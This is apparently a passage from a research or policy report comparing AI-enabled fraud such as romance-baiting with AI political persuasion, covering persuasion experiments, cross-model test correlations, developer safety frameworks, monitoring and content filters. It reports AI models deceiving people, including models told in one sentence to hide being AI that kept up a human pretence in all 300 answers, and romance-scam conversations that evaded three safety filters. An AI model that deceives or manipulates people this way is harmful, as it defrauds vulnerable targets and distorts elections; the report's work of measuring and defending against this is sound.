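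The effects on actions were smaller. In finance, 62% of people staked at least some of the extra bonus after talking to the explicitly steered model, compared with 52% after reading the cards. In policy, 15% donated, compared with 12%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Participants in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, the Indian participants were more likely to commit themselves or give up money, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. An assessor therefore can't use a change in belief in one country to predict actions in another.

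Manipulative cues made less difference than one might expect. The researchers counted cues only in the policy studies, where 30.3% of the model's responses contained at least one under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering, but the two kinds of steering did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes. Across all three domains, they differed significantly on three of the 12 outcomes: strengthened beliefs in finance and both belief outcomes in health.

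People who received appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their beliefs or act as the model wanted. Maligning an out-group and casting doubt on people's sources of information were associated with more change in belief. These are correlations, and the model may have used guilt mainly when someone was already resisting. The researchers did not adjust for the number of correlations they tested. Such cues are also difficult to count. The AI judge they used got 95% of the clear examples right but only 57% of a harder set.

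### What one model can't show

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that no domain was highly predictive of the others. In her summary for Google DeepMind, King writes that success in one domain did not predict success in another. Because the researchers tested only one model, Gemini 3 Pro, this can only mean that the size of the effect varied between domains. They would need to test several models to find out whether those that do well in one domain tend to do well in another. Gemini 3 Pro may well do worse in health than in finance, but a model that beats it in one could still beat it in the other.

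The control groups also differed in a way that affects the ranking of the domains. The researchers presented the health cards as reviews from a focus group, the finance cards as analysts' views and the policy cards as summaries of search results. The health cards were much more persuasive than the finance cards. The raw counts give these percentages for the explicitly steered model and the cards:

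| Domain | Strengthened: model | Strengthened: cards | Flipped: model | Flipped: cards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public policy | 56% | 47% | 49% | 31% |
| Finance | 49% | 17% | 65% | 35% |
| Health | 59% | 58% | 55% | 46% |

The model's odds ratio for strengthening beliefs was highest in finance, even though it strengthened beliefs least often there, because the finance cards hardly strengthened anyone's beliefs. The result for flipped beliefs is more convincing, since the finance cards flipped slightly more people than the policy cards did, yet the model's lead over the cards was still larger in finance than in policy. An assessor should therefore not treat the difference between 4.76 and 1.04 as a measure of how much better the model is at influencing people about money than about health.

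The finance studies tested investment advice rather than fraud. Participants believed they were trying out an AI investment platform, so they knew they were talking to a machine and had no reason to think it was a friend. They chose between two plausible funds, and they could stake the bonus for a chance to double it at the risk of losing half, which could be a sensible bet. Asking for a financial adviser counted as a success for the model, whereas a scammer would try to keep a victim away from one.

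The evaluation is a good reason to test each domain separately. But because it left out romance and companionship, it can't show whether a model that is good at political argument would also be good at romance-baiting.

### Facts in politics, trust in fraud

The most successful tactics in the two kinds of experiment look different. In the political experiments, instructions to use facts and evidence worked best. Hackenburg and colleagues also tried deep canvassing, in which a persuader asks about someone's own experiences and listens without judging. This is probably the political technique most like a scammer's early conversations, and it did significantly worse than telling the model to be persuasive. In the week-long experiment by Gressel and colleagues, by contrast, the AI's largest lead over its human rivals was in emotional trust.

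The settings differ too much for this contrast to settle the question. The political conversations lasted nine minutes on average, which is hardly long enough to build close trust. A model that talked to voters every day for a month might persuade them through trust, and a scammer presenting a fake investment also needs facts, or claims that look like facts.

Emotional trust doesn't always lead to action. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports experiments that varied the emotional language and personality of a chatbot asking for charitable donations. The changes affected trust and empathy but didn't consistently affect how much people gave. A fraud test that recorded only trust could therefore overstate a model's ability to defraud people. Hölbling and colleagues reviewed persuasion experiments and found that almost all reported outcomes without measuring the psychological process that produced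 them, so there is little direct evidence of why people give in to either deception or persuasion.

Some evidence suggests that the two hazards share tactics. In the quiz experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat paid human persuaders at both honest and dishonest argument. An analysis of the messages in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* suggests that the model may have succeeded by expressing more conviction than people did. A confident tone could help a scammer as well as a campaign. But Claude deceived people only by making bad arguments about quiz questions and didn't invent an identity or relationship, so the experiment shows an overlap between honest and dishonest argument, but not between argument and fraud.

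*Among Them* (2025) had eight models play a game based on Among Us, in which players try to identify impostors hidden among them. Between them, the models used 22 of 25 known persuasion techniques. Even if models use the same techniques in deception and political persuasion, those techniques may not work equally well in both. Models that wrote more tended to win fewer games, whereas in political conversations the AI's advantage over expert humans depended largely on writing long replies full of claims. If that difference holds with human targets, writing at length could make a model better at political persuasion but worse at deception.

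### The dispute over personalisation

Personalisation is an obvious candidate for a tactic that scammers and campaigns share, since both want to say the right thing to each person. In four studies with 1,788 participants in total, messages that ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more influential than messages it had not personalised (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*).

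Hackenburg and colleagues found a small benefit from personalisation, averaging 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). They tried three methods: describing the participant's views in the model's instructions, training the model on personalised conversations, and using a reward model that took personal data into account. Some versions included nine facts about each person, such as age and party. No method added more than one point in any study.

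Studies of political messages also disagree with each other. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, researchers showed 10 real political adverts to one group of 440 people and another of 804. People rated adverts as more persuasive when the text suited their level of openness to new experiences. However, those adverts may not have changed people's opinions, which is what Hackenburg and colleagues measured.

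Akbulut and colleagues suggest that some of the conflict comes from differences in how researchers define and carry out personalisation. Adapting a message to someone's personality is different from telling a model which party they support. It may also matter whether a profile is added to a conversation or to a fixed message. A model in a conversation can respond to whatever a person types, even if it starts with no information about them, so a profile has less to add.

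Errors in personalisation are another reason for mixed results. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for donations and found that correct personalisation raised donations in one study but not in the other. Messages personalised for the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones. A campaign that guesses wrongly about many voters could lose what it gains by guessing correctly about others.

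Personal information may be more useful in fraud than its small benefit in politics suggests, because scammers use it for more than adjusting an argument. A chatbot can explain a tax policy without any information about the voter, but a scammer impersonating a company's chief financial officer needs to know that officer's name. The man who deceived Jackie Crenshaw sent her food because he knew she worked long hours, which made him seem to care about her. To measure the effect of such details, researchers could randomly vary the information the model receives about each target in a fraud test and compare how often people comply.

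### What a model could bring to both

Some abilities would plausibly help with both hazards. One is writing fluently in the target's language, which matters to a syndicate in Myanmar messaging Americans and to a foreign state trying to influence an election. Another is adapting when someone raises a doubt or changes the subject.

Memory is useful for both, but more so for a long deception than for a short persuasive conversation. A romance-baiting scammer who forgets the name of an invented daughter may lose a victim after weeks of work, while a political chatbot can persuade people in nine minutes without remembering any earlier conversation. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that ChatGPT already stores memories about users and draws on them in its answers. A developer that improves this feature for ordinary users could therefore make a model more useful for romance-baiting while hardly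 changing its score on a short test of political persuasion.

A model also needs these abilities to teach French or handle customer complaints, so a correlation between fraud and political scores could come entirely from abilities that developers want every model to have.

Both kinds of attacker also depend on work that a persuasion test doesn't measure. A fraudster has to research the victim, and may need a bought identity, a cloned voice and bank accounts to receive the money. A campaign needs a way to reach voters, such as adverts, phone numbers or a network of fake accounts. A model that can search the web and run many accounts could help a lot with this work even if it were a mediocre persuader. Two models with the same persuasion score could therefore differ greatly in how much they help an attacker.

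### Fifteen models on nine tests

Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, come closer to comparing the two abilities across models. They ran 15 models, from small downloadable ones to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, through nine published persuasion tests. One was MakeMePay, the con-artist game. In another, the model had to win support for claims about social and political issues. GPT-4.1-mini played the target in every test that needed one.

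They measured how similarly the tests ranked the models using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Among the eight tests that gave consistent results, the average correlation was only 0.25. Random error in the tests could explain very little of the disagreement.

The tests fell roughly into two groups. The five tests of rational persuasion correlated moderately with each other, at 0.56 on average. The three tests of manipulation barely correlated with those five (0.06) or with each other (0.03). With so few tests, the division could be due to chance, and it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for having tried 18 ways of grouping the tests.

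These figures suggest two separate abilities, or even that deception is not a single ability, though refusals explain some of the pattern. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five rational persuasion tests and in the bottom two on all three manipulation tests. It refused nearly every MakeMePay conversation, and the researchers scored each refusal as zero. Excluding refusals and empty answers raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34.

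Some models avoided a task without openly refusing. In a test that asked for a paragraph supporting a false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim 64% of the time. When it did support the claim, it convinced the target 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. Counting only paragraphs that supported the false claim changed this test's average correlation with the other reliable tests from −0.26 to 0.38. Some of the apparent gap between honest and deceptive persuasion therefore came from models' unwillingness to do the task rather than a lack of ability.

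General ability also complicates the comparison. The researchers measured it with one exam in knowledge and reasoning and one test of following instructions. The ranking on social and political claims closely matched the ranking on general ability (a correlation of 0.90), but the MakeMePay ranking was unrelated to it (−0.04). When the researchers controlled for general ability, the average correlation between the persuasion tests fell from 0.25 to 0.15. Once refusals and general ability are both accounted for, the tests may share very little specifically persuasive ability.

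This is evidence against relying on a single persuasion score, but it isn't enough to establish how the two hazards are related. GPT-4.1-mini may respond to a con artist very differently than a lonely person with savings would. All 15 models were also released versions with their safeguards in place, so MakeMePay scores are a poor measure of how well the models that refused most could deceive.

Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, found even less agreement between tasks. They tested six models in 13,590 scenarios across six settings. For five of the settings, they compared how the models ranked when the instructions permitted manipulation. The average rank correlation between settings was 0.055. The model that was most manipulative in a debate was the least manipulative as a salesperson answering questions about a product.

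The debate roughly corresponds to political argument and the sales task to fraud, but the researchers scored them differently. In the debate, they measured how far the model shifted the beliefs of three AI jurors. In the sales task, they counted false or misleading answers, whether or not anyone would have believed them. The comparison is therefore between the model's efficacy at persuasion and its propensity to deceive.

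### The missing experiment

A better experiment would run the same models through a fraud test and a political test with human participants. The fraud test would follow the week-long design, with targets who didn't know they were talking to an AI and were asked to give up something of value. The political test would compare participants' opinions with those of a control group. Developers could supply versions of their models from before the final safety training, so that refusals didn't hide what the models could do.

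The number of models matters as much as the number of participants, because each model provides only one point in the correlation. With eight models, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to reach the usual 5% significance level. Random error makes that harder. Suppose the true correlation between the two abilities is 0.8, and 70% of the variation in scores on each test reflects real differences between models. The correlation that researchers should expect to observe is then:

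0.8 × √(0.7 × 0.7) = 0.56

An experiment with eight models would probably miss this shared ability, even though it is a strong one.

| Models tested | Correlation needed for significance | Approximate chance of detecting the shared ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.71 | 30% |
| 15 | 0.51 | 60% |
| 30 | 0.36 | 90% |

The fraud test would also need many people. If about 30% of targets complied and the models' true compliance rates had a standard deviation of five percentage points, researchers would need roughly 200 people per model to reach the 70% in the example. That comes to 1,600 people for eight models and 6,000 for thirty, each talking to a model for a week. Gressel and colleagues finished with 22 participants. To recruit fewer people, researchers could run all thirty models against simulated targets, then repeat the test with people for a few models to check that the simulated targets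 rank them correctly.

Researchers would then control for general ability with a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two scores are related among models of equal general ability:

partial correlation = (r<sub>FP</sub> − r<sub>FG</sub> × r<sub>PG</sub>) ÷ √((1 − r<sub>FG</sub>²) × (1 − r<sub>PG</sub>²))

Here r<sub>FP</sub> is the correlation between fraud and political scores, and r<sub>FG</sub> and r<sub>PG</sub> are their correlations with general ability. If r<sub>FP</sub> is 0.6 and both r<sub>FG</sub> and r<sub>PG</sub> are 0.7, the partial correlation is (0.6 − 0.49) ÷ 0.51, or about 0.22, so general ability would account for most of the correlation between the two scores.

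The uncorrected 0.6 might be enough for a developer that only wants to know whether a political test can stand in for a fraud test, but relying on the political test alone would be risky for a model with unusual training. For example, a company could train a companion chatbot to be exceptionally good at keeping people attached without making it any better at political persuasion, and the political test would not detect the change.

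Including two tests for each hazard would help, such as romance-baiting and executive impersonation for fraud, and policy opinions and candidate choice for politics. If the two fraud tests correlated closely with each other but weakly with the political tests, that would be good evidence of separate abilities. If the two fraud tests barely correlated with each other, an assessor would have to test each kind of fraud separately, regardless of how either correlated with the political tests.

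Training experiments could answer the question with far fewer models, because researchers would change the ability themselves and see what else changed. Two teams have done the first half of such an experiment by making models more persuasive, but neither reports testing whether the models also became better at fraud. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and found that even small models became significantly more persuasive in simulated tests. Hackenburg and colleagues made models more persuasive to people by using a reward model to choose each reply.

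The reward model raised the number of checkable claims in downloadable models' conversations by about 1.15 on average. If most of its benefit came from those extra claims, it might do little for a scammer trying to seem affectionate. To find out, researchers could apply it to one copy of a model, leave another copy unchanged and run both through the fraud test. They should also train a copy to build emotional trust and measure whether it becomes better at changing political opinions. Another copy, given the same amount of training on an unrelated task such as customer service, would show whether any improvement came simply from more practice at conversation.

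## Setting thresholds and choosing safeguards for each hazard

Before anyone has run those experiments, developers have to decide which models need extra safeguards. A model's score on a political persuasion test may be a poor predictor of how well it could defraud people, so each hazard needs its own capability threshold, measured in its own units.

### What to count

For fraud, an assessor can measure the money obtained per 1,000 contacts, or count the people who do what the attacker wants, such as entering a password. The baseline should be skilled human fraudsters who use an ordinary chatbot, because a syndicate already has such people.

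A model can be dangerous without outperforming human scammers. A scam that takes $20,000 from one in every 1,000 targets loses money if each conversation costs $200, but is very profitable if each costs $2. A fraud threshold therefore has to account for the cost per conversation as well as the success rate.

The unit for population-scale persuasion is the lasting average shift multiplied by reach. In an election, that is how many percentage points of the vote a campaign has moved by polling day.

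| | Targeted deception | Population-scale persuasion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit | Money or acts obtained per 1,000 contacts | Percentage points of the whole electorate's vote on polling day |
| Comparison | Skilled fraudsters using an ordinary chatbot | A control group |
| Example threshold | At least two-thirds of what the fraudsters obtain, at no more than a tenth of their cost | A shift of at least half a point |
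| Evidence that would trigger it | A week-long trial that can't show the model falls short | An experiment with a follow-up weeks later, plus evidence that someone could reach enough voters |

The numbers are only examples, and choosing them means deciding how much harm is acceptable. Researchers can't hire criminals for the fraud trial, but they could hire the professionals who test companies' employees by trying to deceive them.

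A model should count as below the threshold only if the trial shows that it is, because otherwise almost any model would look safe in a small study. Google applies a similar rule in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), adding safeguards when it can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold. If skilled people succeeded with 30% of targets and the model with 10%, researchers would need about 115 people in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that the model is below the threshold.

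For persuasion, an assessor can calculate how much of the electorate a campaign would have to reach:

reach needed = 0.5 ÷ (average effect on the vote × share of the effect that lasts)

In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, the pro-Harris model raised the stated vote for Harris by 2.1 points, and the pro-Poilievre model raised the stated vote for Poilievre by 7.2. If a third of each gain lasted until polling day, the American campaign would have to get 71% of voters to chat with its model to reach the threshold, and the Canadian campaign 21%. A campaign that recruits people through adverts is unlikely to reach either share. A company whose chatbot half the country already uses might reach 21% of voters, though not 71%, so the pro-Poilievre model could be below the threshold for one attacker and above it for another.

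### OpenAI's persuasion levels

OpenAI used a single scale for both hazards in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023).

| Level | How persuasive the model's content is | Consequence OpenAI expected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Negligible |
| Medium | Like typical human writing, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Help for biased journalism, voter turnout campaigns, typical scams and spear phishing |
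| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | Able to make "almost anyone" act on a belief that is against their own interests | A weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI based the scale on how much human persuasion a model could provide at almost no cost. This was a sensible starting point because the cost of a conversation matters a lot to both scammers and campaigns.

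The top level is much less useful, because OpenAI defined it by a model's power over almost any individual rather than by how many people the model could reach. An assessor who waited for a model that could persuade almost anyone would miss both hazards, because a romance-baiting syndicate can get rich from one target in 1,000, and a campaign can win a close election by changing one vote in 100.

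The scale also ranked scams as less severe than political influence. OpenAI listed scams under Medium, and its rules allowed it to release a model that was still rated Medium after safeguards. A model could become much better at scamming people than a typical scammer and still be rated Medium, because the description of High concerned national influence.

The High threshold would have been hard to test for, because researchers can't recruit a comparison group of country-wide change agents. The AI that out-persuaded champion debaters and professional canvassers in the 2026 experiments was clearly above Medium by OpenAI's wording, but nobody could tell from those results whether it had reached High.

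### Why OpenAI dropped the category

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. Under the new version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could be the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
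- **Net new:** nobody could have caused it at that scale, at that cost or with that little skill using the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to undo it.

OpenAI said that persuasion risks did not fit these criteria, but did not specify which ones they failed. It also argued that many of these risks need society-wide solutions, such as standards for recording where an image or video came from. In the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it would handle persuasion by restricting political campaigning and lobbying with its tools and by investigating misuse, including influence operations. The explanation does not mention scams, although OpenAI had previously put its tests of deception and social engineering under persuasion.

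Fraud probably fails the severity criterion. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years, or about $19 billion a year. Even if AI had caused all of it, the annual total would be well below hundreds of billions. The criterion is harder to apply to elections, because a changed result has no obvious dollar value.

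Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found only one technical reason for excluding persuasion, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He accepts that a developer can leave out harms that people could repair once they noticed them. But people persuaded by a model may not want to repair anything, and a model at the old Critical level could persuade them that it wasn't dangerous. He thinks this problem begins well below Critical and that waiting until persuasion becomes dangerous defeats the purpose of a preparedness framework.

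The effects measured so far are too small and short-lived to stop a society from correcting its mistakes. In the longest follow-up, only 14% of the AI's effect remained after 5 to 10 months. But an election winner stays in office even after voters return to their earlier opinions, so the harm can last longer than the persuasion. Mowshowitz's argument also applies to romance-baiting, since a victim who is still attached to the scammer may refuse help from family or a bank.

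*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports other objections. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, said the decision ignored how much more dangerous persuasion could be for children and people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it was a mistake to downgrade deception while models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might lower the priority of a risk just as their models came close to posing it.

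Radsch's objection matters most for fraud, where a few very vulnerable people can suffer most of the harm. A model's effect on the average person may poorly predict how much money those vulnerable people could lose to it.

An AI safety researcher with no ties to OpenAI defended the decision to Goldman and Kahn on condition of anonymity. He said that pre-release tests measure persuasion and manipulation poorly, and that these risks are vaguer and more mixed than those of weapons or cyberattacks. He thought it reasonable to deal with malicious uses through the terms of service.

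He is right that persuasion can do good as well as harm, because the same ability can talk people out of conspiracy theories. He is only partly right about measurement. Experiments with tens of thousands of people have measured average effects on political opinions quite precisely, though they can't show how many voters a campaign would reach. Tests of fraud are weaker, since nobody can ethically measure real losses. But OpenAI also relies on indirect tests for biological weapons, such as asking a model to solve laboratory problems, and it still tracks that risk, so imperfect measurement alone is a weak reason to stop testing.

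### Google's threshold and the Gemini 3 Pro result

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. In version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" through its interactions with people. The changes must also be likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory and expects that it may change substantially.

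"Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. Google therefore can't use criminals' existing access to other chatbots to argue that a model is below the threshold. It can consider that access later, when it decides whether its safeguards are sufficient.

Google also sets an alert threshold to warn that a model may reach the main threshold before the next assessment. When a model sets off the alert, Google assesses how close the model is to the main threshold and plans a response. If the model is still far from the main threshold and the risk is acceptable, the response can include changing the alert threshold.

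Google reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold for manipulation. The model was more effective at manipulation than the comparison without generative AI, but not significantly more effective than earlier models. In cybersecurity, it reached the alert threshold but not the main threshold.

This result is some evidence that Gemini 3 Pro wasn't unusually good at changing views on policy, money or health, but hardly any evidence about romance-baiting. Google DeepMind (2026) describes its manipulation studies as the foundation for testing the model, and those studies left out romance and companionship.

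The comparison with earlier models could also miss a gradual increase. Suppose each of five new models shifts opinions by one point more than the last, and the test can detect only differences of three points. The test would show no significant difference between any model and the previous one, even though the total increase would be five points. An alert threshold would catch this if Google kept it fixed.

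If a model did reach the main threshold, Google recommends protecting it from theft by insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It thinks stronger security would hinder innovation too much, given that the harm would develop fairly slowly and society could defend itself. This reasoning is plausible for a campaign to change public opinion but less convincing for fraud, because a syndicate that stole the model could remove its refusals and start using it immediately.

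Google has a lower threshold, called the tracked capability level, for harm that is significant but not severe. It uses these levels for weapons and for models that might escape human control, but not yet for manipulation. A threshold for fraud would fit well at this level, since scams do serious damage without approaching the scale of a pandemic.

### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

OpenAI addressed manipulation again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The risks the framework covers include a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

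These figures are far lower than those in the Preparedness Framework, but the words "single incident" still exclude most fraud. Reaching $1 billion would take 40 frauds the size of the one at Arup, or 50,000 victims losing $20,000 each. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil targeted about 50,000 people in a month, so every one of them would have had to lose $20,000. The investment fraud reported to the FBI in 2025 cost more than $8 billion, but that was the total from many separate crimes.

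Whether fraud reaches the limit depends heavily on what counts as one incident. If an assessor treats each victim separately, even Jackie Crenshaw's loss of about $900,000 is less than a thousandth of the limit. A large syndicate might reach it if the assessor counts all the frauds it commits with one model together. A better rule for fraud would add up the extra losses that all criminals using a model are likely to cause in a year.

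A stolen election may cause no deaths, and its harm may have no dollar value. OpenAI doesn't exclude such harm, because its definition includes other severe harm, and it lists influence operations and election interference under harmful manipulation. But assessors have no figure to apply to them. The number of votes changed, compared with the usual winning margin, would be a more useful measure than dollars. Deaths from vaccine refusal can at least be counted, but they would be spread across thousands of families and several years.

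OpenAI set three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing beforehand.

### Monitoring after release

Monitoring suits fraud fairly well because a successful scam leaves a payment and usually a victim who eventually complains. If the scammer used a commercial chatbot, the developer may also have a record of the conversation. Workers in the scam compounds pasted victims' messages into ChatGPT to get replies, so OpenAI could see both sides of the exchange. Banning those accounts would come too late for the first victims but could protect later ones.

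Finding the accounts is harder. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 insiders about AI, and 30 said that workers reached ChatGPT through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. Developers therefore can't rely on looking for suspicious users in Myanmar or Cambodia.

Scammers are also rare among a chatbot's users, which makes false alarms a serious problem. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a scammer, and a detector flags 90% of scammers and 1% of everyone else. Among a million accounts, it would flag 90 scammers and about 10,000 innocent people. Now suppose the developer bans a flagged account only if a bank or dating site has also reported the user. If such reports exist for half the scammers and one in 10,000 innocent users, the developer would ban 45 scammers and about one innocent person. Sharing reports could do more good than slightly improving the detector.

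Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure about the Chinese dating app shows that a developer can learn a lot about an operation that uses its model, including the number of personas, messages and recipients. But at least 25,000 people had already chatted with the personas, and the disclosure came five months after the activity it described.

Population-scale persuasion usually leaves no payment or complaint to investigate. Late discovery is also a bigger problem, because a developer that finds an influence operation after polling day can't change the result. An open campaign may have nothing to hide, so the developer only has to decide whether to allow it. If it refuses, the campaign can use another company's model.

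OpenAI's preference for monitoring is therefore easier to defend for fraud than for influence operations, the example it gives. Researchers can also measure political persuasion better than fraud before release. A developer could reasonably run a controlled experiment on political persuasion before every major release and, for fraud, combine a smaller set of trials with reports from banks and victims.

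Neither kind of monitoring works for a model that people can download and run on their own computers. The developer can't see the conversations, ban a user or take the model back, so it can act only on what it learns from tests before release. Those tests have to allow for improvements that others might make, such as the reward model that made the small Llama 3.1 8B as persuasive as GPT-4o. OpenAI accepts this principle for the capabilities it tracks, and says testers should try extra training on a model it plans to release for download.

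One downloadable model could also lead other developers to weaken their safeguards. Google may conclude that releasing a model adds little risk if a similar one is already public with weaker protection. OpenAI allows itself to relax its requirements in the categories it tracks if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it promises to announce the change and to remain more protective than that developer.

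### Refusals and filters

Refusals work best when someone openly asks for help with a crime, but a romance-baiting scammer can ask a model to be a friendly 33-year-old who remembers what people tell her. In their week-long experiment, Gressel and colleagues needed one sentence to stop the models from disclosing that they were AI. They later put five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", to three leading models 20 times each. All 300 answers kept up the pretence of being human.

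Refusals are also a poor defence against political persuasion, because people have good reasons to ask for arguments on controversial subjects. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that in August 2025 four leading models nearly always tried to persuade people when asked to on controversial and conspiratorial subjects, but did so less often on clearly harmful ones. A developer could tell its model not to argue for conspiracy theories, but a ban on arguing for higher taxes would stop students and speechwriters as well as propagandists.

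Developers also offer filters that scan messages for harmful content. Gressel and colleagues tested three of them on 250 romance-baiting conversations written by GPT-4.1, each lasting seven days with 30 to 50 messages a day. The conversations covered first contact and trust-building, but not the request for money. Three human experts reviewed 40% of them for realism. The researchers also created 250 conversations each for tax scams, online shopping scams and ordinary chat. They counted a conversation as flagged if a filter flagged any message in it.

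| Conversations | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Online shopping scams | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The researchers read the flagged romance-baiting messages and found that every flag was a mistake, so the true detection rate was 0.0%. OpenAI's filter, for example, had classified an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

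The 18.8% rate is much higher than the 0.4% for ordinary chat, but this doesn't show that mistaken flags are a useful clue, because conversation length alone could explain the difference. A filter that wrongly flagged about one message in 1,300 would flag 19% of conversations with 280 messages.

The test doesn't show that detection is impossible. OpenAI's and Google's filters look mainly for abusive language, so their failure on all three kinds of scam is unsurprising. Llama Guard did well on scams that contained threats or suspicious payments. Real conversations may also contain clues that GPT-4.1 left out.

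Gressel and colleagues propose software that scans a whole conversation for a pattern such as fast-growing intimacy followed by talk of investing. This could help if the model handles the entire scam. If a human takes over before money comes up, as the syndicates prefer, the developer would see only the friendly messages. The developer might do better to check the whole account for a combination of signs, such as instructions to deny being an AI, an invented biography and hundreds of conversations with strangers. Companion apps would share some of these signs, so a person should review an account before the developer bans it.

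### Raising the attacker's costs

Arrests do little to deter the syndicates, since authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of perpetrators, a figure cited by Gressel and colleagues. Other safeguards therefore have to make fraud less profitable. Payment checks do this whether the scammer used a commercial model, a downloaded one or no AI.

A bank check that stops half of all fraudulent payments halves victims' losses but doesn't make the scam unprofitable. If each conversation costs the scammer $2 and each victim sends $20,000, the check raises the success rate the scammer needs to break even only from one in 10,000 to one in 5,000.

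Payment checks probably work best against executive impersonation. A company can require a second person to approve large transfers and to phone the manager on a number it already has. Then it doesn't matter how convincing the fake voice was. Romance-baiting is harder to stop because the victim may be moving savings into a cryptocurrency wallet in their own name. A bank can delay the transfer and ask questions, but a victim who trusts the scammer may insist that nothing is wrong.

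Social media and dating platforms can raise scammers' costs earlier by removing fake profiles. Gressel and colleagues report that syndicates often pay $70 to $100 for an identity to set up a profile. If a $100 profile reaches 1,000 people before the platform removes it, it adds only 10 cents to the cost of each contact. If the platform removes it after 20 people, it adds $5. If each conversation costs $2, the scammer would then need one success in about 2,900 contacts to break even, instead of one in 10,000. Quick removal is therefore much more useful than thorough removal months later, especially because scammers soon move their targets to encrypted apps.

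Removing fake accounts also helps against covert influence operations, because it reduces their reach. If a platform removes a network before it reaches half its intended audience, the operation loses at least half its expected effect, even if the model's messages remain as persuasive. Platforms can remove these accounts without deciding whether the messages were true.

It doesn't help against a campaign that texts voters under its own name, or a company that instructs its popular chatbot to favour one candidate. Laws could require campaign bots to identify themselves, though in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that called itself an AI was as persuasive as one that called itself human. For popular chatbots, independent testers could ask the same questions about every candidate throughout a campaign and publish the answers, so that voters and regulators could see any bias before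 polling day.

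## Deciding whether one manipulation category can cover both

When a developer or regulator lists dangerous capabilities, the wording under each heading determines which tests a developer must run. Unless "manipulation" clearly includes fraud, a developer can run an experiment on political persuasion, skip testing for fraud, and report that it has dealt with manipulation.

### What the current definitions include

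The European Commission (2025) published a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It lists four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", and the targets must be "large populations" or "high-stakes decision-makers". The means can be persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, particularly in long conversations and where people can't reasonably detect the influence.

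Those means fit a romance-baiting scam very well, but the targets the definition names don't. Jackie Crenshaw was one person, and not a high-stakes decision-maker in the usual sense. However, a syndicate that messages 50,000 people in a month is arguably targeting a large population. The Code's glossary defines neither term, so a developer could read the definition either way.

Under the AI Act, a risk must also be "systemic", which means, among other things, that it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A developer could argue that fraud fails this condition, because workers in scam compounds were already using ordinary ChatGPT in 2024. But the same argument would also exclude much political persuasion, since a reward model made the small Llama 3.1 8B as persuasive as GPT-4o. A developer that excludes fraud for this reason should explain why it still includes elections.

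The Code could also cover fraud as an additional risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers must always assess the four named risks but are expected to identify others too. The Code's examples of what to consider include economic security and illegal or false content. Covering fraud this way is weaker, because each developer decides whether to include it.

The European Partnership for Democracy (2025), a network of organisations that support democracy, considers the Code too vague even about elections. It objects that the Code mentions risks to democracy only under harmful manipulation. In fact, the Code also lists democratic processes among its examples of what to consider, but developers have more freedom in how they treat those examples than in how they treat the four named risks.

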